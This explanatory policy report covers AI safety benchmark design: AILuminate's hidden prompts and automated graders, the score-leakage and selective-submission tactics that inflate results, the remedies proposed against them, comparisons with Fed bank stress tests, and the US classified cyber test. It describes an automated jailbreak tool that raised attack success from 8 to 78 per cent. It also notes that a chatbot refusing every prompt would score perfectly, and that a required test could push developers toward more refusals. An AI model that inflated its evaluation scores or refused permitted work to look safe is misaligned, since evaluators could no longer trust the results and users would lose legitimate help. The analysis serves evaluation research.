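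### Standardising the report or the method

A common test would stop developers from choosing their own, but they could train models on it if it were public, and it might be out of date within months. Standardising the reports instead would avoid both problems, because a checklist like STREAM doesn't get easier as models improve and nobody can train a model to answer it. It would also take little extra work, since companies already have most of the information. European regulators could start by requiring a public STREAM-style report, with the dangerous details removed, instead of a summary.

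But good reports don't make scores from different tests comparable. Two companies could describe their hacking tests perfectly, and a reader would still not know whether 40 per cent on one test was more worrying than 60 per cent on the other.

A standard method would get closer. It could fix the number of attempts, the tools and computing power available to the model, the time given to outside evaluators and whether safeguards are on, while leaving the questions open, as Europe's road test for cars leaves the route open. The "standardised protocols" in Article 55 seem to mean something similar, and the code already contains parts of such a method. In the earlier example, a rule on the number of attempts would have removed the whole difference between 30 and 83 per cent. But the questions could still differ in difficulty, and a company could still pick easy ones.

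Prandi and colleagues suggest either a single benchmark built around the code's list of dangers or a set of specialised ones. Either would fill the empty rows in their table. But they warn regulators against relying too heavily on standard benchmarks, and recommend combining them with red-teaming and monitoring of models in use.

The AI Office could make some comparisons itself without a new law. It could use its power to evaluate models to give several companies' models the same unpublished tests under the same conditions, and so audit the results that the companies report. Because no law would name the tests, the Office could replace one as soon as it became too easy for the models. The Office would need more technical staff than it has. The experts who led the drafting recommended recruiting them as Britain's institute does, by approaching leading researchers directly and paying far more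 than the usual government rate.

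## AILuminate: a common test with hidden questions

AILuminate is a safety test for chatbots that gives every developer practice questions but keeps the scored questions secret. No law requires it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that supports AI testing tools.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the test. Some of the paper's roughly 100 authors work at universities, others work at companies that make AI models, such as Google, Meta and NVIDIA, and one works at the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that sponsored the project could have their own systems included in the first results.

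### Twelve hazards and two sets of prompts

The test covers 12 hazards. Five could lead to physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons such as nerve gas or anthrax. Another five are non-violent crimes (including hacking), hate, defamation, breaches of privacy and breaches of intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings.

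MLCommons hired three suppliers to write new prompts, then randomly drew a practice set and an official set from the same pool. Each set has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 per hazard. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can ask for the rest. The official set is confidential. A company that takes the official test gets a grade report but can't see which prompts its chatbot failed.

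Some prompts imitate a user who asks plainly for something harmful, and others imitate one who adds a simple excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who keeps adjusting the attack until it works. In a side study for the project, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that makes such adjustments, and within five steps the tool raised the success rate of its prompts from 8 to 78 per cent.

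### How the grading works

Grading 12,000 answers by hand would be slow and hard to do consistently, so a group of language models labels each answer safe or unsafe. To train some of these models, MLCommons had people label a sample of answers, with three raters for each. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their labels. Otherwise a developer could use the same models as a filter in its chatbot and block the answers that would lower its score.

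The top grade has a fixed threshold, while the other grades depend on how a chatbot's share of unsafe answers compares with a reference. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and uses the worse of their scores.

| Grade | Share of unsafe answers | Example, if the reference is 2 per cent |
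|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1 per cent | Up to 0.1 per cent |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference | Up to 1 per cent |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference | 1 to 3 per cent |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3 to 6 per cent |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6 per cent or more |

A relative scale gets stricter as small open models improve, so MLCommons doesn't have to keep choosing a new pass mark, but a chatbot's grade could drop even if the chatbot hasn't changed. A grade of "Good" also only means that a chatbot is about as safe as a good small model of the time, which may not be safe enough for a particular use.

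### The published grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems tested in English. None got Excellent. Four got Very Good, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small open model Gemma 2. Eight got Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two models from the French company Mistral got Fair on their own and Good when a filter checked their answers. OLMo, an older model that MLCommons included as a control because its makers had done less safety work on it, got Poor. All these models date from 2024, so the grades are little help in choosing a chatbot now.

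Taking part is voluntary. In its French results, MLCommons names three systems that met the conditions for inclusion but don't appear: xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a version of Llama adapted by NVIDIA. Their makers either prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the results out. Outsiders can't know whether the missing grades were good. A legal requirement would take away the makers' choice to stay out.

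### Practice scores and hidden scores

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the practice and hidden sets are balanced so that a chatbot should score about the same on both. If a chatbot did much better on the practice set, its developer would probably have trained it on the practice prompts. But no comparison of the two scores seems to be public for any model, and MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid developers from publishing practice results. MLCommons asks companies with a large gap to contact it privately. Publishing the gap for each model would be an easy and useful check.

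But a small gap wouldn't rule out an inflated score. The same suppliers wrote both sets of prompts in the same style, so training on the practice prompts could inflate a chatbot's official grade without creating a gap. Spiesberger and colleagues' model similarly improved on the unseen half of a reasoning test. Detecting this inflation would take prompts with a different design, like the audit items in American school tests.

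The licence for the practice prompts prohibits training on them, and MLCommons can permanently ban a system that breaks the rules. Enforcement looks weaker, because Ghosh and colleagues report in a checklist at the end of their paper that MLCommons had not put canary strings in the practice prompts, had not made developers sign a promise not to train on them, and had not monitored the internet for leaked test prompts.

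### Criticism of the grading

Much of the criticism comes from people who built the test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes BenchRisk, a method for assessing how benchmarks can mislead their users. BenchRisk began as a list of faults AILuminate's developers found in an early version of the test.

A chatbot that refuses every prompt would get a perfect score, because AILuminate measures harm but not usefulness. MLCommons acknowledges this but thinks such a system would be an outlier. That is probably true in a voluntary scheme, since nobody would buy it. A required test would push developers to refuse more prompts, and China's cap on refusals shows one way to prevent that. Specialised advice has a similar loophole. Graders check whether medical, legal or financial advice comes with a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is correct, so a developer could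 raise its grade by adding one sentence to every answer.

The automatic graders' mistakes are the largest known source of error. MLCommons tuned the graders to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so they also label many safe answers unsafe. The same bias affects the reference models' results, which reduces its effect on grades, as Ghosh and colleagues argue, but does not remove it. Suppose one chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1 per cent of prompts and the reference model to 2 per cent, so the chatbot should get Very Good. If the graders catch 95 per cent of unsafe answers but also flag 2 per cent of safe ones, the measured rates will be about 2.9 and 3.9 per cent. The chatbot will then appear to give three-quarters as many unsafe answers as the reference model, and will get only Good. A chatbot that gave no unsafe answers still could not get Excellent, because these graders would flag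 2 per cent of its answers.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty around a score can cover more than one grade. That is tolerable in a rough guide for buyers, but a regulator that blocked a product for a grade of Fair would find the decision hard to defend in court.

### A jailbreak test and a risk label

In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues introduced a second benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to the same hazards when someone uses a jailbreak. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 systems tested got a lower grade under attack than under ordinary prompts, and none got better than Good. A system could give unsafe answers to as many as 23 per cent of prompts and still be graded Good, because grades were relative to a reference that was itself so easy to attack.

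MLCommons withheld the names of the systems. In its guide to the jailbreak test, it warns that the graders' error rates are ["not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions"]. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026 but still listed the test as a draft in June.

In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced a "Global Assurance Program" with backers including KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The program will give developers private benchmarks to use before release, with practice tests to guide their tuning and official tests for verified results. MLCommons also plans a simple risk label for managers and buyers. It has said that companies have little long-term incentive to cheat on AILuminate, but that incentive will grow if customers start to choose chatbots by the label.

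The new service may also weaken one of the test's defences. The 2025 checklist ruled out running evaluations on demand, so that a developer couldn't score its model repeatedly. A service built into developers' everyday work will make that rule harder to keep, unless MLCommons strictly limits the official tests.

### How a score leaks hidden questions

A developer can exploit hidden prompts without reading them, because each score reveals a little about them. If a chatbot would answer 90 per cent of all prompts about a single hazard safely, its score on a test of 1,000 such prompts will differ slightly from 90 per cent by chance. The typical difference, called the standard error, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points.

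Now suppose the developer makes 20 equally safe variants of the chatbot and has each one scored. The highest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 91.8 per cent. If the developer publishes only that score, the chatbot will seem to give almost a fifth fewer unsafe answers than it does.

The calculation assumes that chance affects each variant's score independently. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so the gain would usually be smaller. It would also shrink to about half a point on the full set of 12,000 prompts. A developer just below a grade boundary might still find the gain worthwhile.

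The problem gets worse when a developer uses earlier scores to design the next attempt. On a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a contestant could submit 100 sheets of random answers and reverse every sheet that scored below half. A final sheet that gives the most common answer to each question after the reversals would score about 60 per cent, although the contestant would still get only about 50 per cent on new questions. A chatbot developer couldn't copy this trick exactly, but one that keeps only the changes that raise its score is doing something similar.

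### Revealing less with each score

One remedy is to tell developers less about their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a scoreboard for machine-learning competitions that reports a new score only if it beats the same team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its old score again. Suppose the margin is three points and a developer's first chatbot scores 90. A variant that scores 91.5 is still reported as 90, so the developer can't tell whether it was slightly better, slightly worse or the same. If the developer tries 19 more variants, all equally safe, the chance that any of them will register as an improvement is only about 12 per cent.

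Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle, and found that it withstood practical attacks and still gave useful rankings. But the Ladder also hides real improvements when they are small. In the example, if a chatbot became two points safer, its score would usually stay the same.

A team can also get around the Ladder's limits by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, and with the cube of the precision wanted. Ten accounts would require about ten times as many items as one, and halving the error would require about eight times as many. A regulator using the Ladder would therefore have to treat a company, its subsidiaries and its contractors as one team.

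Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It needs one set of data that the developer can see and one that stays hidden, and AILuminate already has both. The tester scores the chatbot on each set. If the two scores are close, the tester reports only the score on the visible set, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the hidden one. If they are far apart, the tester reports the hidden score with a little random noise added.

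For example, a chatbot that scores 94 on the practice prompts and 93 on the hidden ones would get 94. One that scores 94 and 86 might get 85.7, and its developer would learn that the practice score was misleading. Each such warning uses up part of a fixed budget, and the tester stops answering when it runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad guesses the method can handle grows with the square of the size of the hidden set, so doubling the hidden prompts allows about four times as many.

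The noise would be legally awkward, because a company might fail by less than the tester had added. Neither remedy protects prompts that the developer can read, and neither would detect a chatbot that had learnt the style of both sets.

### Choosing the best of many submissions

Developers do submit many variants when a scoreboard's rules allow it. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having members of the public vote for the better of two answers to the same question. Users write the questions as they go, so there is no fixed list to memorise. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied.

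In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. Some of that gain could reflect real differences in quality, since a company may well release its best variant. The researchers therefore also entered their own variants in the live Arena and found that submitting several could raise a developer's ranking even when the models were identical.

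The Arena measures which answers people like, not safety, so the size of the effect may be different on AILuminate. But companies could use the same method on any test that let them choose which results to publish. AILuminate's rules require the system a company advertises to match the one MLCommons tested, but a company could still test 20 variants and sell the luckiest one. A regulator could require developers to register every official attempt in advance and publish all the scores.

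### What each defence costs

MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a model does better on the old prompts than on new ones of the same difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked. This comparison can reveal only large leaks, because with 1,000 prompts of each kind and a pass rate near 90 per cent, chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap. Someone also has to pay for the new prompts and keep them as hard as the old ones, which the English exam authorities struggled to do. Rotation also makes progress harder to track, and MLCommons does not allow comparisons between grades from different versions of its test.

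Limiting the number of attempts is cheaper. In the earlier example, cutting the attempts from 20 to three reduces the average exaggeration from 1.8 points to 0.8, and allowing only one removes it. But an honest company then gets less help finding its mistakes, and an unlucky one is stuck with its score. A good practice test partly makes up for this, because developers can tune their chatbots on separate prompts as often as they like, and lucky scores there won't carry over to the hidden set.

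Neither rotation nor a limit on attempts stops a company from recording the questions. When MLCommons tests a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers, it has to send the hidden prompts there. It asks companies not to record them, but it would have trouble catching one that did. Testers can avoid this by running the model in a secure testing environment that holds the questions. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme in which developers submit models for testing on unpublished data, inside a closed system. The programme began with results from one model on three image-analysis tasks, which ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists as quantum science, genomics and public safety. It will accept very few other models at first.

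Such a test could be a heavy burden for a frontier developer, which would have to let its model, perhaps its most valuable secret, run on somebody else's computers. The tester would need enough hardware to run the model and would have to reproduce the filters that protect the public version. Otherwise it would be testing a different product, as CAISI did when it ran DeepSeek's models without the company's filters.

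All these defences make it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are any good. Anyone could look for the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public, but no outsider can examine AILuminate's official prompts. A company that gets a bad grade also can't challenge the verdict on a particular answer. Even the origin of the openly available sample is hard to confirm. MLCommons' *Technical Users* says it comes from the official test, whereas the paper and MLCommons' list of common questions say it comes from the practice set. The first version is probably a slip, since it would mean that a tenth of the hidden test was public.

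Releasing official prompts once they no longer count would let researchers check them for ambiguous questions, gaps and unfair marking. But this would come too late for any company already harmed by a bad question. It would also show developers the style of the next test, as released papers did in Texas. Some prompts about weapons or child abuse might be too dangerous to publish. The tester would also need a steady supply of new prompts to replace the released ones.

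AILuminate's open sample is a partial substitute. Its 1,200 prompts come from the same pool as the hidden ones, so if researchers found that 5 per cent of them were flawed, the figure for the hidden set would probably be between 4 and 6 per cent. A government that classified its whole test would lose even this check. However, researchers can't use the sample to find mistakes by the secret automated graders. To check for those, MLCommons or a regulator could let independent researchers read a random selection of official answers in confidence, mark them by hand and publish how often they disagreed with the automated graders.

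## Bank stress tests: should a regulator publish the test?

MLCommons keeps AILuminate's graders secret so that developers can't build chatbots around them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, long kept the models behind its annual test of large banks largely secret too. The banks sued, and the Fed now publishes the models. An AI regulator would face many of the same arguments, although an AI developer can learn the answers to a test more easily than a bank can.

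### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

The test dates from the financial crisis. In a speech republished by the Bank for International Settlements, Fed governor Michael Barr recalled that people lost confidence in the large banks in 2008, amid questions about the losses those banks faced.

Each year the Fed makes up a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices, share prices and interest rates. Banks supply data on their loans and investments. The Fed then uses its own models to estimate what each bank would earn and lose over about two years.

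The losses come out of the bank's capital, the money that belongs to its shareholders. Regulators express capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the 32 banks in the 2026 test would lose nearly $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent. Every bank would stay above the legal minimum.

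Since 2020 the result has also determined how much capital a bank must hold. According to Particle News, every large bank needs a capital ratio of 4.5 per cent plus a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5 per cent, and the very largest must hold a surcharge on top. The buffer is roughly the fall in the bank's ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends. If a bank's ratio falls from 13 per cent to 9.6 and its dividends would take off another 0.6 points, its buffer is 4 per cent and its total requirement before any surcharge is 8.5 per cent.

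If that bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a change that improved its result by half a percentage point would free $2.5 billion for lending or for shareholders. A bank gains from any improvement until its buffer reaches the 2.5 per cent floor, whereas English schools gained most from raising the results of pupils just below level 4.

### What the Fed kept back

The Fed used to publish its scenario each February and the results in June. It described its models in some detail but withheld the full equations and their coefficients, the numbers that determine, for example, how much a rise in unemployment adds to credit card losses. It also ran the test on the banks' holdings at the end of the previous December, so a bank that saw the scenario in February could no longer change the holdings being tested.

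The Fed kept its models secret for two main reasons. Banks that knew the models could change their holdings to improve their results without becoming safer. They might also copy the models and stop thinking for themselves about what could go wrong. Barr has compared full disclosure to handing out a test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

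### The lawsuit and the new rules

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on changes to the test, citing developments in administrative law. Bank trade groups sued anyway to preserve their right to a legal challenge in case the changes fell short, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*. They objected to the secrecy of the test but said, as Banking Dive reported, that they supported a capital buffer and the use of stress tests to set it.

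The Federal Reserve (2025) gave them most of what they wanted in October, when it asked for comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios. Banking Dive reported that Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal.

The Federal Reserve (2026) made the scenarios final in February with few changes. It also froze the banks' buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones from models that took account of the comments. Governor Barr dissented again, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that the freeze was an example of the stagnation that public comment would cause, because banks would keep buffers based on outdated risks.

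The Fed's board adopted the final rules by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comment every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

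Some of the new rules may make gaming harder. With averaging, a flattering result in one year has half its former effect on that year's buffer. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the larger loss will count, so a temporary hedge against only one of them may be useless.

By 5 December the trade groups had decided to withdraw their lawsuit, according to the financial news site CFi.CN, so the case will probably end without a ruling on whether the law requires the Fed to publish its models.

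### The legal case for publicity

The banks relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making the rule binding. They argued that the Fed's models and scenarios were in effect rules, because they determined how much capital a bank had to hold. In a letter to the Fed, the securities industry group SIFMA (2026) said that public feedback on the test was critical to the Fed's compliance with the Act.

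A bank that can't see the formula can't predict how a new kind of loan will affect its capital requirement, so it may avoid the loan or hold extra capital just in case. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also presented publication as a matter of due process. She says in RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025) that regulated firms should have clear rules and that the public should be able to scrutinise how regulators set capital requirements.

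Publishing the test also limits what officials can do without explaining themselves. If the formula is secret, a bank can't tell whether a higher requirement reflects more risk, a mistake or an official's dislike of the bank. In a 2024 statement, the House Financial Services Committee raised the possibility of rogue officials with political aims. Publication reduces this danger but does not end it. SIFMA complained in *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency, But Leave Key Questions* that the Fed could still design each year's scenario without having to explain its choices well enough.

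The remaining argument for publication is that outsiders will find errors. A Fed official who supported the proposals argued, in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), that feedback would help the board improve its models and scenarios. PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) mentions a correction to the published model documentation, which is a small sign of such scrutiny, though correcting the documentation does not by itself make the test more accurate.

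Barr's best objection is that banks will look only for the errors that raise their requirements. Suppose a model contains ten mistakes that each raise a bank's requirement by $100 million and ten that each lower it by the same amount, so they cancel out. If the bank reports only the first ten and the Fed corrects them, each correction will be right, but the requirement will end up $1 billion too low. Academics and campaigners could report the other mistakes, but they have less money at stake and no access to the bank's data.

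The Fed mostly resisted this pressure in the first round of comments. According to PwC, the Fed largely kept the steep fall in commercial property prices that commenters had wanted to soften. But Barr, a Fed governor, argues that the Fed had already weakened the models before anyone commented. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he calculated that three of the revised models would have made the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to its model of banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely on the industry's own estimates, and banks would have a reason to make them more optimistic.

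### Will banks shape their portfolios to the model?

A bank can take advantage of a published model wherever it predicts lower losses than the bank's own analysts do. Suppose the Fed's model predicts losses of 4 per cent on one kind of loan and 6 per cent on another, while the bank's analysts expect 7 per cent and 5 per cent. If the bank moves $50 billion from the second kind to the first, its losses in the test fall by $1 billion, but its analysts would expect its losses in a real recession to rise by $1 billion.

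Barr also expects window dressing, in which banks adjust their holdings for the date the test uses. The 2026 test allowed this, because the Fed published the proposed scenarios in October 2025 and used the banks' holdings from the end of that year. A regulator can prevent this by using holdings from a date before it publishes the scenarios. But an earlier date doesn't help with the models, which banks can study all year.

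The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, argued in 2024 that such fears were misplaced or greatly overstated. Its members would benefit from lower requirements, but its practical argument is reasonable. A bank has to buy and sell real assets to change its result, and examiners can see the trades. An official quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, said supervisors would watch for changes in banks' portfolios and act on them.

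The House committee replied, more cleverly, that if banks could improve their results without reducing their risks, the fault would lie in the models, not in publishing them. That is true, but every model of a bank has such faults, and keeping the model secret at least makes the faults harder to exploit while the Fed looks for them.

There is no good measurement yet of gaming under the new rules. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' capital fell by less in the 2026 test than in any other since the 2020 reform. Gaming could produce that result, but so could healthier banks, the changed models or the scenario, which Barr placed at the mild end of the historical range.

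Better evidence comes from the surcharge on the largest banks, which follows a published formula. Fed economists Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende found in a 2020 note that these banks lowered their surcharges by cutting certain derivatives in the last quarter, when the formula measured them. So banks do respond to a public formula when money depends on it, though cutting derivatives at year-end is easier than rebuilding a loan book.

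The Fed could check for score inflation with an audit test of its own, by running a second, unpublished model on the same portfolios.

### One model, one blind spot

Barr also worries about a "model monoculture". Once banks know the Fed's model, they may manage their business by it and spend less on their own risk analysis. They may also crowd into the same assets that the model predicts will lose little. If the model is wrong about those assets, the banks will all lose money at the same time.

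Suppose each of ten banks has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a danger. If they work independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, it is one in five. Real banks were never that independent, since they hire from the same universities and read the same research, but moving them all to one model still removes some of the protection their differences provide.

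Before the 2008 crisis, the US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies, used a stress test to set how much capital they had to hold, and published the test's details as a regulation. Both companies kept passing until 2008, when the government had to take them over. In a 2015 study, the economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator had never updated the mortgage default model while the rule was in force, and had assumed too small a fall in house prices. The test therefore greatly underestimated the losses.

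This supports Barr's warning about stagnation more than the warning about gaming. It doesn't prove that publication caused the stagnation, since a regulator can also neglect a secret model, but a formal regulation is slower to change than an internal spreadsheet.

Keeping a stress test secret doesn't fix it if it leaves out an important risk. In its main scenario for 2022, the Fed assumed very low interest rates, which are common in recessions. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank wasn't yet subject to the test, but the test wouldn't have covered the risk of rising rates anyway.

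Using several scenarios helps, and the Fed has been experimenting with more of them, including high inflation during a recession and the failure of large financial firms that aren't banks. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would go further. 鲍 reports that he thinks the Fed should stop using the stress test to set capital requirements and use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then have less to gain from gaming the test, but the Fed would need another way to set capital buffers.

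### Lazear's model of announced tests

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear asked when a tester should announce what a test will cover. He compared tests to speed traps. If the police have only a few cars and tell drivers where they are, people slow down on those roads and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere, unless the risk of a fine is too small to deter them, in which case they don't slow down at all.

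The same reasoning applies to a course with ten topics, two of which will be on the test. A pupil loses 10 points for each tested topic they haven't learned. If the tester draws the two topics at random and keeps them secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of being on the test, so skipping it loses the pupil 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average. The pupil will learn a topic only if they mind the effort less than losing 2 points. If the tester announces the two topics, the pupil is certain to lose 10 points for skipping either one and loses nothing for skipping any of the other eight.

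| Cost of learning one topic | Topics learned if the choice is secret | Topics learned if the choice is announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy works much better for the pupil who learns easily. The pupil with a cost of 4 gives up under secrecy, because learning everything would cost 40, while learning nothing brings an average penalty of only 20. Announcing the topics gets this pupil to learn two topics. At a cost of 12, even a certain penalty isn't enough to make a pupil learn.

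The tester can also change how much pupils study. If the test covered five topics instead of two, skipping any topic would carry an average penalty of 5, and the pupil with a cost of 4 would learn all ten even if the tested topics were secret. Raising the penalty for failing from 10 to 25 would have the same effect. But if a pupil who fails can try again, the real penalty might be 4 instead of 10. Skipping a secret topic then carries an average penalty of 0.8, and even the pupil with a cost of 1 stops studying. A Chinese company that can adjust its chatbot and reapply also faces a weaker penalty, though a delay of several months may still be expensive.

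When pupils differ, a common test can't suit them all. With these numbers, secrecy produces more learning on average if more than a fifth of pupils have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 4. But the first group then learns everything and the second learns nothing. That could be bad for AI safety, since the developers who give up might be the ones most likely to cause harm.

### Does the model fit an AI developer?

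The calculation assumes that pupils respond only to the expected penalty, that all topics are equally useful and equally hard, and that learning one doesn't help with another. It also assumes that the test is accurate and that pupils can pass a topic only by learning it.

The last assumption fails for an AI developer that can see the test items. Suppose it can make its system safe on one topic at a cost of 4, or train it on the published items for that topic at a cost of 0.1. Either way it avoids the penalty of 10, so it will train on the items. If that training teaches the system nothing beyond the items, the system gets a perfect score without learning any of the ten topics. With secret items, this developer's system would also have learned none of them, but its score would have been accurate. For a developer that can make its system safe at a cost of 1 per topic, publishing the items would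 reduce the number of topics learned from ten to none.

Lazear's case for announcements therefore supports publishing the subjects of an AI test, but not its questions. A developer that knew the test would cover nerve agents but couldn't see the questions would have to work on how its model handles the subject, or at least the kinds of question it expected.

Topics in AI safety aren't separate either. Suppose a developer could pay 15 for a general improvement that covered all ten topics, or 4 to fix each topic on its own. If the regulator kept the tested topics secret, the developer would face an expected penalty of 20 for fixing nothing, so it would buy the general improvement. If the regulator announced two topics, the developer would fix only those, for 8. So secrecy can work even when single topics are expensive to fix, provided that the general improvement costs less than the expected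 penalty. If it cost 25, the developer would do nothing under secrecy, and announcing the two topics would be better.

Nobody knows what general safety costs, and for some dangers no developer may know how to achieve it, however much it spends. A regulator can't raise penalties without limit, because a small company can go bankrupt and a large one can lobby against them. The assumption that topics matter equally is false, since helping with a biological weapon is far worse than defaming somebody. The model also doesn't fit dangerous-capability tests, where a developer may want a low score.

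Regulators have one advantage over Lazear's tester because they don't have to leave out eight topics. The European code lists only four dangers, so a regulator could announce all four, test every one each time and still keep the questions secret. Developers then couldn't safely skip any topic, although they could still gamble on which situations within each topic the test would include.

If the regulator hid the questions, developers would lose some of the openness that the banks won. A developer that failed couldn't check whether a question was faulty, and a classified test, like the American one for frontier models, would make checking even harder. But the banks mainly wanted to see how the Fed turned their holdings into a capital requirement. An AI regulator could publish the equivalent, such as the subjects, the scoring rule, the pass mark and the graders' error rates, and take comments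 on them. It could also let an independent panel review disputed questions confidentially and remove the faulty ones.

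## The United States' classified test for frontier models

AI developers can't see the test that the US government uses to measure their models' hacking ability, and they may not learn the result. Banks, by contrast, can now read the models behind the Federal Reserve's stress test. President Trump ordered the hacking test on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced what its model Mythos could do.

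### How a model gets the label

The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, consults other officials and then decides which models exceed the threshold. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

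The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early to repair their systems. Under the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to these partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

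The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models. The test is common and secret, but the law doesn't require developers to cooperate with it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, pointed out that only part of the arrangement is voluntary. ["You can decline the program. You can't decline the label,"] he wrote, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The label has few legal consequences so far, but a later law could add some.

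### What is known about the framework

The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and outsiders had expected to read the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

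Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

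The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and alter. This is an odd gap in a test of hacking ability, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it once people have copied it. The gap is less serious for now because the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

Even the companies involved have trouble consulting the rules. At a meeting in early August, officials showed them the final document but didn't let them scan or photograph it, according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026). One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies outside the meetings know even less. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), critics warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

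The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, according to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government responded with 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

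### The case for secrecy

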